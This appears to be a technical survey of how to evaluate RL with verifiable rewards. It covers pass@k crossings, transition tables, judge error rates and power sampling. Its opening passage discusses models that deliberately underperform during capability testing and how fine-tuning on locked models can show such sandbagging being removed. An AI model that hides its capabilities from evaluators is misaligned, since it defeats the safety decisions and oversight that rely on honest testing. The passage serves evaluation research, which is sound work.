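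All of this still gives only a lower bound on capability, and a safety decision requires an upper bound. Redwood Research describes what an evaluator would have to show to establish one in two cases. In the first, the danger comes from people who misuse the model, so the evaluator has to argue that the testing team has more skill and labour than those people, and repeat the test as public methods improve. That argument is hard to make for a model with published parameters, because no team can match the combined skill and labour of every researcher who might work on it later.

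In the second case, the danger is that a model performs better in use than in testing, possibly because it underperformed on purpose. If the evaluator relies on fine-tuning, the argument needs three claims.

1. Any underperformance on the test tasks also occurs on the training tasks. If there are ten dangerous tasks and the evaluator trains on five, a model that underperforms on only one of the other five will keep doing so.
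2. The training penalises underperformance. This fails if the demonstrations, or the people grading the answers, are worse than the model.
3. Training removes the underperformance that it penalises. Too few examples may leave it in place, and so may a penalty that is small because the underperformance is rare.

Locked models provide evidence mainly for the third claim. Redwood Research accepts that all of these models were deliberately built to underperform, and that underperformance with a natural cause might respond differently to training, but it thinks tests on a few varied examples would largely answer this concern. A harder problem is that researchers can only hide a skill they have already observed, so they can't build a locked model to test for an ability that no known method brings out.

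## Comparing a base model with its RL-trained version

Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems with probability 0.05 per sample. After RLVR, it solves six of them with probability 0.9 and never solves the other four. Its pass@1 rises from 0.05 to 0.54. But the base model's pass@64 is 1 − 0.95^64 ≈ 0.96, while the trained model's reaches only about 0.60. The two pass@k curves cross at about 18 samples.

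It is hard to verify that a model never solves a problem. If the trained model's success rate on the four lost problems is 0.001 rather than zero, its average pass@64 across all the problems is still only 0.62, but its average pass@4096 is 0.99. A crossing therefore shows that training lowered some success rates, but not by how much. The average can also hide gains, because a newly solved problem and a newly lost one cancel out.

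### The crossing curves

The dispute over RLVR began in April 2025, when Yue and colleagues reported similar crossings across several subjects. They compared models trained with reinforcement learning with their starting models. Other teams had trained the mathematics and programming models, and Yue and colleagues trained the one used for the image tests.

| Subject | Starting models | Tests |
|---|---|---|
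| Mathematics | Qwen2.5 base models (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters), Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K, MATH-500, Minerva, OlympiadBench, AMC 2023, AIME 2024 |
| Programming | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+, MBPP+ |
| Mathematics with images | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MathVista, MathVision |

Only the mathematics row starts from base models. Yue and colleagues gave both models in each pair the same prompt, without worked examples, and sampled them at the same temperature (0.6) and top-p (0.95). They limited most answers to 16,384 tokens. They drew 128 samples per problem on most of the larger mathematics sets and 1,024 on the two small competition sets, AMC and AIME.

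With one sample (k = 1), the trained models did better. As k grew into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them on all six mathematics benchmarks. On Minerva, a set of 272 university-level problems in mathematics and science, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points, or roughly 24 problems, at k = 128. Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, two models known for strong AIME results, started nearly 30 points ahead of their base models on AIME 2024 but fell behind as k increased. The programming and image tests gave curves of the same shape.

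The prompt was usually the one used in RL training, which probably put the base models at a disadvantage, so a badly chosen prompt is unlikely to explain the crossing. A more plausible cause is that the trained models' output is less varied, because a model that repeats itself gains little from extra samples. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its next-token distribution had the same entropy as the base model's. Its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's, so reduced variety explains only part of the difference.

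### Whether the trained model's solutions were already there

Yue and colleagues also listed which problems each model solved. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On about 50 LiveCodeBench problems, both models solved 19, the base model alone solved four, and the trained model alone solved one.

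These lists are too short to establish a loss. If training had changed no success rates, the four differences on AIME would still all favor the same model one time in eight. The lists are stronger evidence that the trained model gained little on these problems.

The next test used perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × sum over the T tokens of log P(token | problem and earlier tokens))

For each of two AIME problems, Yue and colleagues sampled 16 answers from the base model and 16 from the RL-trained model. The trained model's answers had low perplexity under the base model, similar to the base model's own most typical answers. Yue and colleagues conclude that the trained model's reasoning paths were already in the base model's distribution.

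The test covers only two problems, and averaging over tokens can hide the step that matters. Suppose a 1,000-token solution contains one decisive token to which the base model gives a probability of one in a million. That token adds 13.8 nats to the total log loss, but averaged over 1,000 tokens, this raises the perplexity by only about 1.4%. The solution's perplexity would look ordinary, even though the base model would almost never write it. The test shows that reinforcement learning did not produce an unfamiliar style of text, but it can't show that the base model would reach the same solutions in a realistic number of attempts.

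### Six algorithms and three checkpoints

Because published models differ in data and settings as well as algorithm, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with six RL algorithms on the same 2,000 olympiad-style problems and tested it on 821 held-out problems. They define the sampling efficiency gap as the base model's pass@256 minus the trained model's pass@1. For RLOO, which had the highest pass@1 on the held-out problems, the gap is 41.0 points according to the table of scores (69.1 − 28.1) and 42.6 according to the text. The gap was above 40 points for every algorithm.

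If the base model's pass@256 is a ceiling, current training captures well under half of what is available. But pass@256 counts lucky answers as successes, so part of the gap may be impossible to close for any method that gets only one attempt.

The same table shows little sign of lost coverage. On the held-out problems, the six trained models had a pass@256 between 67.0% and 69.7%, compared with 69.1% for the base model. On MATH-500, all six scored slightly above the base model. Those scores come from fairly short training, and the loss of coverage became clear when Yue and colleagues continued the GRPO run.

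| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@1, held-out problems | Pass@256, held-out problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

By step 150, pass@1 on held-out problems had risen by 14.9 points, out of a final gain of 18.1, and coverage (pass@256) had fallen by only 0.8. The remaining 300 steps raised pass@1 by another 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by another 4.4. A comparison at one checkpoint can therefore support either side of the dispute, depending on the checkpoint.

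### The contrast with distillation

Distillation fine-tunes a model on solutions generated by a stronger one. Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and the distilled model's pass@k curve stayed well above the base model's at every k. They conclude that distillation adds reasoning patterns from the stronger model, while RLVR stays within what the base model can already do.

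DeepSeek's distillation data differed from its reinforcement learning data, which makes that comparison hard to interpret. In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset, DeepMath-103K, once with supervised fine-tuning and once with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. The table gives pass@256.

| Benchmark | Base model | After fine-tuning | After DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
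| AIME 2024 | 63.3% | 63.3% | 66.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 50.0% | 63.3% | 56.7% |
| AMC 2023 | 100% | 100% | 92.5% |
| MATH-500 | 96.4% | 99.0% | 95.2% |
| Minerva | 63.2% | 66.9% | 55.2% |
| OlympiadBench | 78.2% | 81.8% | 72.9% |

With one sample per problem, DAPO scored higher than fine-tuning on MATH-500 (85.0% against 78.2%) and Minerva (40.8% against 36.0%). Fine-tuning gave broader coverage, which fits the fact that it trains on written solutions. These can contain steps the model would never have tried, while DAPO's reward only marks the model's own attempts as right or wrong.

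Fine-tuning also lost problems on OlympiadBench, where it gained 49 and lost 25, while DAPO gained 25 and lost 61. Any training that changes shared parameters can lower the success rate on some problems, so losses aren't specific to reinforcement learning. A wider curve doesn't prove that fine-tuning taught the model new mathematics, since imitating long, careful solutions could bring out skills it already had.

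### Counting only sound reasoning

A correct answer counts toward pass@k even if the reasoning is wrong, so Yue and colleagues also read the trained model's solutions to the problems it rarely solved. For AIME, they first removed 12 of the 30 problems because the base model could sometimes guess the answers without writing any reasoning. The trained model had at least one sound solution for 23 of 25 problems on GSM8K and 4 of 6 on AIME, slightly fewer than the base model. On the image problems, both models had at least one sound solution for 7 of 8.

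One solution they present as correct contains two arithmetic errors. The task is to find how many residents own all four of a ring, golf clubs, a spade and a bag of sweets, given the number who own each. The base model sets up a valid equation but adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and later writes 805 where it needed 905. The errors cancel, and the model gets the right answer, 73. A reader who cares about method might pass this solution, but a strict grader would fail it.

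Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that such cases account for the base models' apparent lead. Their metric uses the ordinary estimator with a stricter count. If D of G samples have both a right answer and sound reasoning,

CoT-Pass@K = 1 − C(G − D, K) / C(G, K)

Suppose 4 of 256 samples reach the right answer but only one of them reasons soundly. Pass@64 is 0.69 and CoT-Pass@64 is 0.25.

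Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version that other researchers had trained from it. Under ordinary pass@k, the base model again overtook the trained model as k increased. Under CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every K up to 1,024. The AIME 2025 result is more convincing because those problems appeared after the base model's training data ended. On MATH-500 and AMC 2023, the models differed little because the base model also soon found sound solutions. On Minerva, the trained model showed no improvement. Wen and colleagues suggest that its training on mathematics with whole-number answers did not carry over to physics problems with free-form answers.

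The AIME result depends on the model used to judge the solutions. There were too many to check by hand, so Wen and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, to check each one three times. They report results under three rules for accepting a solution: at least one check passes, most pass, or all pass. They also read the judge's verdicts on some of the hardest problems and found convincing rejections, including one of a solution in which the base model wrongly assumed that a rhombus was a square but still got the right answer, 480.

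Their examples focus on flawed solutions that the judge caught. They don't show how often it rejects sound ones, and that error would affect the two models differently. Suppose the judge rejects 60% of sound solutions from either model. If the base model has three sound solutions to a problem among 1,024 samples (K = 1,024), there is a 22% chance that the judge rejects all three and the base model gets no credit. A trained model with 300 sound solutions would almost certainly still get credit.

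The error rates may also differ, because the judge is instructed to treat missing steps as a fault and the base model writes much shorter solutions. Wu and colleagues measured an average length of 1,426 tokens before DAPO training and 4,989 after.

Repeating the check helps less than it appears to. If a judge's errors are independent and it accepts a flawed solution 10% of the time, all three checks will accept it only 0.1% of the time. But three checks by one model are likely to share mistakes, as Iyengar found even for judges built on different models. Wen and colleagues note that at least one of their rules classified every difficult case correctly, but this is weak support because the strictest and most lenient rules give opposite answers whenever the three checks disagree, so one of them must be right.

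The paper also gives a theorem about why training should improve reasoning. Let α be the chance that sound reasoning leads to the right answer and β the chance that flawed reasoning does. If α is larger than β, the expected reward for sound solutions is above the group's average, and GRPO makes them more likely. For example, if α = 0.9, β = 0.2 and 30% of solutions are sound, the average reward is 0.41. The expected reward is then 0.49 above average for sound solutions and 0.21 below for flawed ones.

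However, the theorem does not cover solutions the base model could not already produce. It assumes a model that sometimes reasons soundly and shows that training makes it do so more often, which sharpening also predicts. Flawed solutions with the right answer still receive the full reward. In Wen and colleagues' training run, accuracy on many easy questions approached 100% while a substantial fraction of the solutions remained flawed.

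Their evidence weakens the case from AIME, where some of the base model's late successes were evidently luck. It doesn't overturn Yue and colleagues' results on programming, where unit tests make lucky passes rare, or on Minerva, where the stricter metric gave the trained model no advantage.

### Solutions kept, lost and gained

Wu and colleagues sort problems into four groups: those solved by both models, by only the starting model, by only the trained model, or by neither. They use these counts to calculate retention, the share of the starting model's solved problems that the trained model also solves. They use 1,024 to 16,384 samples per problem for most comparisons, and 256 for OLMo.

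| Trained model | Kept | Gained | Lost | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| Nemotron-1-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Nemotron-1-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2-1B, mathematics only | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

For ProRL, an unusually long training run, retention is 2,388 / (2,388 + 175), or 93%. Losses exceeded gains for all eight models in the study, including two not listed here. Sampling noise can't explain ProRL's 175 losses against 48 gains, but it could explain Phi-4's 23 losses against 16 gains. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as Phi-4's would occur about a third of the time.

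Most of the starting models in the table are not base models. ProRL, Skywork and Nemotron started from models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, so their counts measure what reinforcement learning adds to a model that already writes long chains of thought. The comparison of fine-tuning with DAPO is more relevant to base models. In that comparison, DAPO lost more problems than it gained on four of six benchmarks.

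Coverage is also hard to interpret at very large sample counts. On AIME 2024, coverage at 8,192 samples fell from 93.3% for ProRL's starting model to 83.3% for the first ProRL model. Blind guessing among the 1,000 possible answers would reach over 99.9% with that many samples, so neither score provides much evidence about reasoning.

Part of the loss on such benchmarks may come from fewer lucky guesses, because the trained model gives fewer different answers. Wu and colleagues measured how widely final answers varied across 32 samples. For DAPO-32B, the entropy of the answers fell from 1.61 to 0.61 nats, roughly the change from five equally common answers to fewer than two. The model's uncertainty about individual tokens rose, however, so its wording varied more.

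Two other results suggest that the losses are not all due to chance. On the programming problems in LiveBench and version 5 of LiveCodeBench, the first ProRL model lost 34 problems and gained 15. Wu and colleagues also measured the perplexity of solutions written by Claude Sonnet 4. After training, perplexity rose from 1.51 to 1.83 on OlympiadBench problems that ProRL lost and fell from 1.65 to 1.38 on those it gained. Sampling variation would not change the probabilities a model gives to a fixed text.

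Other work, such as *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, supports the same conclusion but is narrower in scope. Yue and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Dang et al. in which pass@k fell during reinforcement learning and did not recover, but that experiment tested only a half-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. These results support the claim that training often sharpens small models, but they are weak evidence for a general limit on reinforcement learning. In Wu and colleagues' table, the net loss is 127 problems for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and between 7 and 15 for the 14-billion-parameter models, although the training recipes and test sets also differ.

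### New solutions hidden by lost ones

A net loss doesn't rule out real gains. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that standard training spends most of its effort where it cannot improve pass@k at large k. The benefit of a small increase in a problem's success rate p is

d(pass@k)/dp = k × (1 − p)^(k − 1)

If each sample solves a problem with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent samples solves it (pass@k) is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and the derivative of pass@k with respect to p is k(1 − p)^(k−1). For k = 256, this derivative is 256 at p = 0 but only about 4 × 10⁻¹³ at p = 1/8, because 256 samples would already solve the problem almost every time. So when one of eight training samples is correct, further training on that problem can make success more reliable but can hardly raise pass@256. The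 update may still change how the model approaches other problems, including ones it rarely solves.

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH for 20 passes through the data. By the end, the model answered 64% of the training problems correctly in at least seven of eight samples. Between the fifth and the twentieth pass, average pass@1 on Minerva and OlympiadBench rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Yue and colleagues' three checkpoints show the same pattern.

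The researchers then followed the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. A noticeable fraction became solvable early in training, but a larger number of previously solvable problems were no longer solved, so the average fell. Some of these changes must be noise. A problem that goes from no correct samples to one is no evidence of learning, because if the success rate stays the same and two batches of 256 samples contain one success between them, that success is in the second batch half the time. If they contain five successes, all five are in the second batch only 3% of the time.

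In a more informative experiment, they repeated the training but updated the model only on problems where all eight of its current samples were wrong. Pass@256 rose above the base model's on two difficult benchmarks. Training only on problems with more correct samples lowered pass@256, and the decline tended to be larger at higher success rates.

This result is surprising because the model never received a reward for a correct answer. Standard GRPO would learn nothing from groups in which every answer is wrong. Chen and colleagues instead gave each wrong answer a reward of −1 without subtracting the group's average, so training made the sampled wrong answers less likely and other answers more likely.

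So the base model's pass@256 is not an upper limit on what reinforcement learning can reach. But the training supplied very little information about how to solve the problems. The simplest explanation is that it made the model's most common mistakes less likely and rarer solutions more likely, which would be elicitation. Sampling the base model at several temperatures would be a useful control, since a higher temperature also shifts probability away from common answers.

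The group of failed problems also probably includes many that were already solvable. A problem with a pass@256 of 99% has a success rate of about 1.8% per sample, so all eight samples will fail 87% of the time.

Chen and colleagues built a practical method on this idea. It weights each problem based on how much its pass@k could still improve and skips problems with very small weights. The table compares the method's pass@256 with that of REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm.

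| Benchmark | Base model | REINFORCE | Weighted method |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 96.2% | 92.0% | 96.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 78.5% | 68.7% | 78.5% |
| Minerva | 80.9% | 72.4% | 81.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 53.3% | 50.0% | 63.3% |

The weighted method also raised pass@1 over the base model on all four benchmarks, for example from 24.4% to 37.1% on Minerva. Its main achievement is improving reliability while keeping the base model's coverage. The 10-point gain on AIME amounts to three problems in a single training run. Stopping another algorithm after five passes instead of 20 recovered much of the lost coverage, so much of the loss can be avoided without a new method.

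Answer extraction is a larger source of uncertainty than these papers suggest. Chen and colleagues counted a response as correct if any boxed expression in it matched the reference answer, and they report that this raised scores, especially on Minerva. Their pass@256 for the base Qwen2.5-Math-7B on Minerva is 80.9%, while Wu and colleagues report 63.2% for the same model, number of samples, temperature and top-p. The extraction rule is the likely cause of this 18-point difference, because the two teams' results on OlympiadBench agree to within 0.3 points. The difference is about twice the loss of coverage that either team attributes to training.

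### What it means to be outside the base model

The theoretical argument for sharpening starts from a common form of the training objective. Let q be the base model's distribution over answers to a problem, π the trained model's, and R the reward, 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Training maximises

average of R under π − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ q)

where the second term penalises distance from the base model and a larger β weakens the penalty. The best possible π is

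π*(y) = q(y) × e^(βR(y)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, substitute π* into the objective. It becomes (1/β) × [log Z − KL(π ‖ π*)], which is largest when the last term is zero, that is, when π equals π*.

The ideal trained model is therefore the base model with the probability of every correct answer multiplied by the same factor. If two correct solutions differ tenfold in probability before training, they still do afterwards. The odds of success, s/(1 − s), increase by a factor of e^β. If e^β is 1,000, a success rate of 5% becomes 98%, and 0.1% becomes 50%. A rate of one in a million becomes only 0.1%, and a rate of zero does not change.

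If RL training only reweighted the base model's outputs, applying a similar reweighting while sampling from the base model should recover much of the gain. Power sampling is based on this idea.

The formula also implies that each problem's success rate rises or stays the same, so pass@k should improve at every k and the curves should never cross. The losses that Yue, Wu and their colleagues measured must come from differences between real training and the ideal.

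One departure is that the model learns only from the answers sampled during training. A solution with a probability of one in a million has about a 0.016% chance of appearing in 160 training samples, so the algorithm will almost certainly never reward it. Another is that the model uses the same parameters for every problem, so a habit that helps on a thousand training problems can hurt on a different one. Many RLVR runs also leave out the penalty. Restoring it did not protect coverage when Yue and colleagues added a small penalty, as pass@1 was similar and pass@128 was much lower.

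The claim that RLVR cannot go beyond the base model's distribution is hard to test. A language model computes token probabilities with the softmax function, which never gives exactly zero. The base model therefore assigns some positive probability to every finite text that the generation rules permit, including a correct proof of any theorem that has one. In that sense, any trained model is a reweighting of the base model, so the claim would be true whatever the experiments found.

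Wu and colleagues count a problem as accessible to a model if the model's success rate on it exceeds some threshold ε under a stated decoding method. With n samples, an evaluator will rarely detect success rates far below 1/n, so the number of samples effectively sets the threshold. The decoding method matters because top-p sampling can reduce a token's small probability to exactly zero. If training lifts a needed token just above the top-p cut-off, the problem will appear newly solvable even though the base model could have solved it without top-p.

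The choice of threshold can decide whether a gain counts as new. Suppose a problem needs five steps, and the base model gets each right with probability 0.1, given that the earlier ones are right. Its success rate is one in 100,000, so 1,024 samples would have only about a 1% chance of including a correct solution. If training raises the probability for each step to 0.9, the success rate is 59%. Someone looking at the individual steps would call this sharpening, because the base model could already do each one, while someone looking at the whole problem would say that training made the model able to solve it. Wu and colleagues suggest that some of ProRL's gains arose this way, from combining skills that were individually unreliable, but they have not tested this.

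### What to report

1. **Both pass@k curves.** Choose the prompt, temperature and number of samples with the same care as for a single model, and mark the k beyond which guessing could account for the successes. Run one answer extractor over both models' outputs.

2. **A transition table.** Count the problems that both models solve, only the base model solves, only the trained model solves, and neither solves. Then build the same table from two independent batches of base-model samples. On 100 problems with a success rate of 0.5%, two batches of 256 samples would produce about 20 apparent gains and 20 apparent losses with no training at all. Retest every gained or lost problem with fresh samples before describing it as either.

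3. **A reasoning check with known error rates.** Hand-label at least 50 correct-answer solutions from each model, taken mainly from problems with few successes and with the model's identity hidden. Compare the automatic judge with these labels separately for the two models, and report both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections. Decide beforehand whether cancelling slips count as sound. Include a programming or formal-proof benchmark, where the check doesn't depend on reading the reasoning.

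4. **Several checkpoints.** Give pass@1 and pass@k at the start, early in training, where held-out pass@1 levels off, and at the end, with a transition table for each. Repeat the run with at least three random seeds, because every method in Chen and colleagues' comparison had only one. If coverage is intact when pass@1 levels off and falls later, the loss belongs to the length of the training rather than to reinforcement learning as such.

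## Recovering the RL gain without training the base model

To test whether RLVR only sharpens a base model, researchers keep the model's parameters fixed, change how it generates answers and measure how much of the RL gain this recovers. Some methods use only the base model's probabilities, while others also run the trained model and use its outputs to help generate the answer.

### Raising whole answers to a power

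The best-known method of the first kind is power sampling, which Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, proposed as a direct test of the sharpening idea. If p(x) is the probability that the base model writes the complete answer x, power sampling aims to draw answers from

p_α(x) = p(x)^α / (sum of p(x′)^α over all possible answers x′)

where α is greater than 1. With α = 4, an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. The method needs no training, answer key or verifier.

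This differs from sampling at a temperature of 1/α, which raises each token's probability to the power α separately, without regard to what is likely to follow it. *Scalable Power Sampling* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a model that has to add 2 and 2. The model starts by planning with probability 0.4 and by guessing with probability 0.6. It answers 4 with probability 0.95 after planning and 0.55 after guessing. The table compares the two methods at α = 4.

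| Path | Base model | Temperature 0.25 | Power distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan, answer 4 | 38% | 16% | 55% |
| Plan, answer 5 | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Guess, answer 4 | 33% | 58% | 31% |
| Guess, answer 5 | 27% | 26% | 14% |
| Correct in total | 71% | 74% | 86% |

The low temperature makes the model guess more often because guessing is the likelier first step. The power distribution gives each first step the weight

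p(step)^α × (sum of p(continuation)^α over everything that could follow it)

For planning this is 0.0256 × 0.815 = 0.021, and for guessing it is 0.1296 × 0.133 = 0.017. The second factor is large when the model is nearly certain how to continue. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (Tomihari and Sato, 2026) proves that this factor accounts for the whole difference between the two methods, and that a sampler can't compute it from the next token's probabilities alone.

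However, a predictable continuation can be wrong. If guessing always led to the answer 5, the power distribution would give the wrong answer 86% of the time, compared with 62% for the base model. Tomihari and Sato show that the power distribution is the ideal result of reinforcement learning when the reward is the log-probability of the answer instead of its correctness. Replacing R(y) with log q(y) in the earlier formula for the ideal trained model gives q(y)^(1 + β), so α = 1 + β. Accuracy therefore improves only if correct answers tend to be the more probable ones.

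### Rewriting an answer block by block

Nobody can compute the sum over all possible answers, so Karan and Du use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which only requires comparing two answers at a time.

1. Write the next 192 tokens at a temperature of 0.25.
2. Pick a random position anywhere in the text so far, and write a new version from there to the end of the block.
3. Compute A = [p(new) / p(old)]⁴ × [q(old) / q(new)], where p is the base model's probability for each version and q is the probability of producing it at the low temperature.
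4. Switch to the new version with probability A, or always if A is above 1.
5. Do steps 2 to 4 ten times, then start the next block, up to a limit of 16 blocks.

The second ratio in A corrects for the low-temperature sampler proposing some versions more often than others. Suppose the new version is half as probable as the old one under the base model, and the sampler is eight times less likely to propose it than the old one. Then A = (1/2)⁴ × 8 = 0.5, and the algorithm switches half the time.

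With enough repetitions, the result follows the power distribution exactly. Using ten repetitions per block is a compromise between matching that distribution and limiting compute, and it still generates about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling for a typical MATH-500 answer.

### Scores against GRPO

Karan and Du compared power sampling with models trained with GRPO on problems from the MATH training set, so HumanEval and GPQA test skills outside math.

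| Model and test | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.25 | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA | 27.8% | 35.3% | 38.9% | 39.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA | 27.8% | 30.3% | 31.8% | 35.4% |

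On MATH-500, power sampling recovers 87% of the RL gain for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 86% for Qwen2.5-7B. Much of this depends on the choice of baseline, since lowering the temperature alone recovers 67% and 54% with no extra computation. Measured from the low-temperature score, power sampling recovers 61% and 70% of the remaining gain. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had also reached 72.2% in Wu and colleagues' tests with greedy decoding and no template, within 3 points of its power sampling score. Two different models have identical scores at temperature 1 on both HumanEval and GPQA, which might be a copying error.

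Power sampling's largest wins over GRPO came on a third model, Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, where it scored 73.2% on HumanEval and the GRPO version scored 13.4%. But GRPO training had hardly worked on this model. It raised the MATH-500 score only from 40.0% to 40.6% and lowered the HumanEval score from 21.3% to 13.4%, so beating it is weak evidence that sampling can replace reinforcement learning.

Power sampling avoided the loss of coverage that often follows RL training. On MATH-500, its pass@k was higher than the GRPO model's for every k above 1 and matched the base model's at the largest k.

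### Cheaper samplers and what they really sample

Several 2026 papers reduce the computation that Karan and Du's method needs. Ji and colleagues avoid rewriting. At each step they take the eight most promising candidates, write eight trial continuations of each, and use these to estimate the second factor in the weight. This was up to about ten times faster than Karan and Du's method and scored 75.8% on MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) keeps the rewriting but skips blocks where the model was confident throughout, and starts most rewrites just before an uncertain token. It also reached 75.8%, with speedups of up to 12.6 times across three benchmarks. Its score is the best of four settings tried on the test itself, though the gain on MATH-500 persisted for most settings in reruns with eight random seeds. *Adaptive Power Sampling for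 LLM Reasoning* (2026) adjusts α for each question, because the best value depends on how much more probable the correct answers are than the wrong ones.

Majority voting can outperform both power sampling and GRPO, depending on the base model. In Ji and colleagues' tests on MATH-500, a vote over 16 samples scored 78.9% with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, above both methods, but 67.0% with Qwen2.5-7B, below both.

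Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, doubt that any of these samplers reaches the power distribution with a realistic amount of computation. As α grows, the rewriting method becomes a hill-climber that rarely accepts less probable text. The estimate from trial continuations has a similar problem. At α = 4, it raises each continuation's probability to the third power, so a continuation 10 nats more probable than another counts about 10¹³ times as much, and the most probable one determines the result.

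They also examined a faster variant called Power-SMC, which extends many partial answers in parallel and regularly replaces improbable ones with copies of probable ones. In one run with 64 partial answers, the effective number fell to about eight within 64 tokens, and the final 64 answers had only six distinct beginnings among them.

A form of best-of-n reproduced most of this variant's gain. It runs several low-temperature samples in parallel and, at fixed intervals, keeps and copies the most likely partial answers. Choosing only at the end seems to work less well, since Ji and colleagues' best-of-32 by likelihood scored 68.4% with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, slightly below a single low-temperature sample. The gain reproduced here is power sampling's gain over the base model, which can be much smaller than the gain from RL.

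To find out whether a better approximation would help, Talwar and colleagues fine-tuned models to match the power distribution. The fine-tuned models came much closer to it, but their accuracy beat low-temperature sampling only when the base model was fairly good at the task. So the benefit probably comes from choosing text to which the model assigns high probability, and the exact shape of the distribution probably matters little. This undermines the theory behind power sampling more than the evidence for latent skill, because best-of-n also chooses among answers sampled from the base model.

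### Harder problems and a stronger RL run

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, evaluated power sampling and several other interventions on the same test. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on competition problems, after removing any that appeared in AIME 2022 or 2023, and chose the checkpoint using separate problems. On the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, with 16 samples per problem and a limit of 8,192 tokens, RL raised pass@1 from 10.00% to 19.32%.

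Power sampling with Karan and Du's settings did not reproduce this. Across the four years combined, it averaged 10.9%, while greedy decoding solved 14 of the 120 problems, or 11.7%. With the larger Qwen3-8B-Base, it scored below greedy decoding on both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. It also raised the share of responses with no final answer from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share that ended in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%. Repetition is an expected failure for a method that seeks probable text, because a model in a loop assigns high probability to each further repeat.

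In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on MATH-500, power sampling recovered only 18% of the RL gain for Qwen3-4B-Base, 19% for Qwen3-8B-Base and 27% for Llama-3.2-3B, far below the 86% and 87% in Karan and Du's results. One reason is that Zhang and colleagues sampled the base model at a temperature of 0.6, which already gave the baseline part of the benefit of sharpening. The RL run itself is probably another reason. Karan and Du's GRPO model wrote answers about as long as the base model's, whereas Zhang and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model learned to write solutions twice as long on AIME. Whether sampling can match RL therefore depends on which RL model it is compared with.

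The improvement on MATH-500 also came mostly from problems the base model could already solve. Over eight runs with Qwen3-4B-Base, power sampling solved 400 of the 500 problems at least once and ordinary sampling solved 408. Power sampling solved only two problems that ordinary sampling never solved.

### Borrowing one token in twenty-five

Zhang and colleagues next tested RL-Replace, a method that gives the base and RL models the same text and compares their most probable next tokens. It samples the next token from the base model unless the two differ, in which case it uses the RL model's token. The tokens differed at about 4% of positions. RL-Replace raised pass@1 to 18.44%, recovering 90.5% of the gain, with a 95% interval from 77% to 109%. On MATH-500, it recovered between 87% and 107% for the three pairs of models. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that Meng and colleagues reported a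 similar result earlier in 2026.

The borrowed tokens affect far more than 4% of the text, because the base model continues from each of them. Answers written this way averaged 6,217 tokens, close to the RL model's 6,504 and almost twice the base model's 3,248.

All 1,920 answers began with "Alright", the RL model's usual first word. Zhang and colleagues therefore forced the base model to start with that word and then let it continue on its own. The table shows how much of the gain this and the other interventions recovered.

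| Intervention on Qwen3-4B-Base | Use of the RL model during writing | Pass@1 | Share of RL gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | None | 11.7% | 18% |
| Power sampling | None | 10.9% | 10% |
| Start with "Alright" | None | 13.2% | 35% |
| Start with "Alright, I" | None | 11.6% | 17% |
| "Alright", then the base model's top token wherever the two disagree | Marks the positions | 14.7% | 51% |
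| RL-Replace | Marks the positions and supplies the tokens | 18.4% | 90.5% |

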